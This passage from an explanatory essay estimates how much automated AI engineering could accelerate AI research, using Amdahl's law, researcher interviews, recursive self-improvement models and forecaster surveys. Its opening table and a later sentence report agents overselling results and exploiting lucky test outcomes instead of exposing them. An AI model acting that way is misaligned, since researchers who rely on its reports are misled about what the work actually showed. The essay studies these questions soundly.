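| Analysing results | Harder | Agents drew sweeping conclusions from small tests and oversold results |

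The main surprise is that agents in 2026 had at least as much trouble turning an idea into a good detailed plan as finding the idea. Owen had left the rating for detailed planning open.

Most participants underestimated the pace of automation. About two years into their five-year forecasts, agents were already writing code and running experiments from a written research question. Only the two extremely optimistic participants had expected this, while the four somewhat optimistic ones had expected better assistants and little full automation. P7 envisioned a model that manages the next large training run. This evidence suggests that hasn't happened yet, but Kirgis and colleagues note OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

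The optimists' estimate that agents could automate at least half of their work is harder to judge, because OpenAI's 46% is a share of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents, not of all their work. The pessimists' main prediction, that AI would have only a modest effect on research, also remains open, because agents could do most of the engineering without making research much faster.

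## How much would automated engineering speed up AI progress?

Six of the eight participants told Owen that an agent able to do one or both of the sample tasks would substantially automate their work. Some of their answers implied that it would automate at least half of their working hours. P4 said that an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments would do the work that fills 60% of P4's time. P8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and two others roughly agreed. Participants expressed slightly more support for debugging, but were reluctant to estimate how much time an agent would save on it. P3 guessed that debugging takes up 70% of coding time, which would be about a third of the week for a researcher who spends half of it coding.

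A simple formula turns time saved into speed:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

If engineering takes up 24 hours of a 40-hour job, or 60%, and AI makes it five times faster, the engineering takes 4.8 hours. The other 16 hours, spent on planning, reading and analysis, don't change, so the job takes 20.8 hours and is about 1.9 times faster. That other work now makes up 77% of the job, up from 40%, so further improvements in engineering speed save less time. If AI makes the engineering fifty times faster, the job still takes about 16.5 hours. Even instant engineering would leave 16 hours of work, which limits the speedup to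 2.5 times.

| Share of work AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | Five times as fast | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about three days in a three-month project) | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 60% (P4's estimate) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 20 |

P1 thought assistive tools would make researchers at most 20–50% faster, which is equivalent to removing between a sixth and a third of the work. P4 expected researchers to become about 2.5 times as fast. Neither estimate is close to a tenfold speedup, which would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

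### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of planning and engineering, and that people can use the time they save equally well elsewhere. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that once AI can do 95% of research tasks, people will move to the last 5%, which will then get 20 times as much effort. The formula's maximum speedup for 95% is also 20 times, so moving people lets a lab reach the limit but not exceed it. A lab would reach it only if its people are good at the remaining tasks, and someone who debugs very well may be mediocre at choosing research directions.

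Hours are also a poor measure of contribution. One of Owen's participants stressed that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than an estimate based on hours. It could be smaller because researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so if a team finishes 2.5 times as many projects, the extra ones will be ideas it had ranked lower. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies already manage to run.

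The effect could be larger because faster engineering changes which research people do. A researcher with ten ideas has to pick one or two if each takes a month to code, but can try all ten if each takes an afternoon. Picking the best idea in advance then matters less, so running more experiments could partly make up for AI's weak research taste. This should work best for small experiments, which are usually limited by coding time.

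Small experiments can mislead, though. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that tested the method only on small models might have dropped it. The interviewees' guesses about the speedup from running smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which is some evidence for the higher guesses.

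More experiments also produce more flukes. If a useless idea has a one-in-twenty chance of looking good in a quick test, a hundred useless ideas will produce about five false leads. Somebody then has to identify these as false, and the agents in InnovationEval were more inclined to exploit lucky results than to expose them.

### Compute as a second limit

Three of Owen's participants thought that compute might hold back automation even after AI became capable enough. They suggested that labs might prefer to use their compute for experiments and larger models if agents needed too much of it.

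Labs have since become much more willing to spend compute on agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this figure but says labs probably still spend much less on running automated researchers than on staff or experiments.

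Forethought's interviews, held in March 2024 and published a year later, explored what would happen if research labour became almost unlimited. The five researchers imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The copies ran on separate compute from experiments, and the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

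Most of the five still named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Forethought summarises their guesses as AI progress becoming 2 to 20 times faster, with high uncertainty.

By the same formula, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour implies that extra labour can't speed up about 50% of the process, and a twentyfold speedup implies about 5%. The interviewees didn't give these percentages, and some may have been thinking of diminishing returns rather than a fixed remainder. But the calculation shows that the speedup depends heavily on how much of the research is limited by chips.

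The individual answers varied even more than the summary suggests. One researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, only 1.5 times faster. Another thought 60 years of progress would take three years, or 20 times faster. A third expected the next three years of progress to come ten times faster, but the next ten years of progress to come only about three times faster. Forethought found all five researchers through its professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a broader sample might have given lower guesses.

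That scenario automates planning and analysis as well as engineering, so automating engineering alone should help less. Suppose people's work takes half of a project's calendar time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. An agent that removes 60% of the people's work would shorten the project by only 30%, making it about 1.4 times as fast instead of 2.5 times.

Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress, because models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year and that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends equal about a 13-fold increase in compute each year. If research on better methods went twice as fast and training compute grew as before, the yearly increase would be about 40-fold. At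 the old pace, a 40-fold increase takes about 17 months, so doubling the speed of research would make overall AI progress about 1.4 times faster.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue against treating compute as a decisive limit. They imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress than today's labs should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

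This is a good argument against the view that labour hardly matters, but it doesn't show how much extra labour would help. A restaurant with one oven serves far fewer meals if it loses most of its cooks, but hiring ten times as many cooks won't produce ten times as many meals. Labs may similarly already have enough staff to keep their chips busy.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software research alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a related delay, the long time researchers need to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

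### Could the speedup sustain itself?

The calculations so far treat the speedup as a single gain. Eth and Davidson ask whether AI that did all the research could make progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. They argue that the chips used to train such a system could then run enough copies to do the work of millions of top researchers. Better software would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. Diminishing returns work against this, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

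They illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

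Eth and Davidson express this as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. From past improvements in AI and other software, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. But researchers had more compute every year during those improvements, so for a fixed stock of chips they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which means progress could either accelerate or slow down. They give a 30–60% chance of a self-sustaining acceleration if AI research becomes fully automated, hardware stays fixed from then on, and society doesn't intervene. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation.

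All of these results assume full automation, which engineering agents alone don't provide. Suppose AI does only the 60% of the work that is engineering. Better models can speed up that work, but the lab can never exceed 2.5 times its original speed because people still do the other 40% at their old pace. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to keep taking over new kinds of work, including choosing research directions and interpreting results.

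Even if the early gains from automated engineering can't sustain themselves, they could still bring full automation closer, because faster engineering helps researchers build the systems that will later plan and analyse experiments. If full automation is six years away at today's pace, a 1.4-fold speedup would cut that to a little over four years, and a twofold speedup to three. Chan and colleagues also cite modelling in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

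Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, that gain would have to roughly double research productivity, which is about 15% per point.

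Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If it applied only to engineering, and engineering was 60% of the work, overall productivity rose by a factor of about 1.8, or 4% per point. The most recent points may be worth more than these averages. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

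### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey that asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) whether AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029. This meant that "effective compute" would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better methods, and it measures the better methods by how much extra compute older ones would have needed to match a newer model.

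The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI engineering tasks, and many already expected it by 2027. One participant doubted that the tasks covered enough of AI research, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter. By contrast, the experts thought a threefold speedup was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

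A threefold speedup would be hard to achieve through engineering alone. Both groups thought it unlikely that the growth of physical compute would accelerate much, so most of the gain would have to come from better methods. Research on methods would have to go nearly six times faster, based on the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The forecasts are weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

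### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, discoveries should be arriving faster. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an analysis of public records up to August 2026, found a sharp rise in discoveries of security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. The rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, although the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The case for mathematics is now stronger, because three months after the records end, Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

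The records closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. The analysis covered seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better or faster. In one, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. In another, an AI system cut the record for training an image classifier on a single chip by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds, which was not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

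These contests should suit automated engineering well because the goal is clear, a computer measures the result, and each attempt needs little compute. If many small experiments could easily replace good judgement, the effect should have appeared here first. Its absence counts against the most optimistic view of small experiments.

It is less informative about progress inside AI companies, which may keep their best discoveries secret. Anthropic also deliberately limited how much the public version of Fable 5 could help with developing leading language models. OpenAI did announce that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Such gains could add up to a substantial acceleration, but outsiders can't tell how often they occur.
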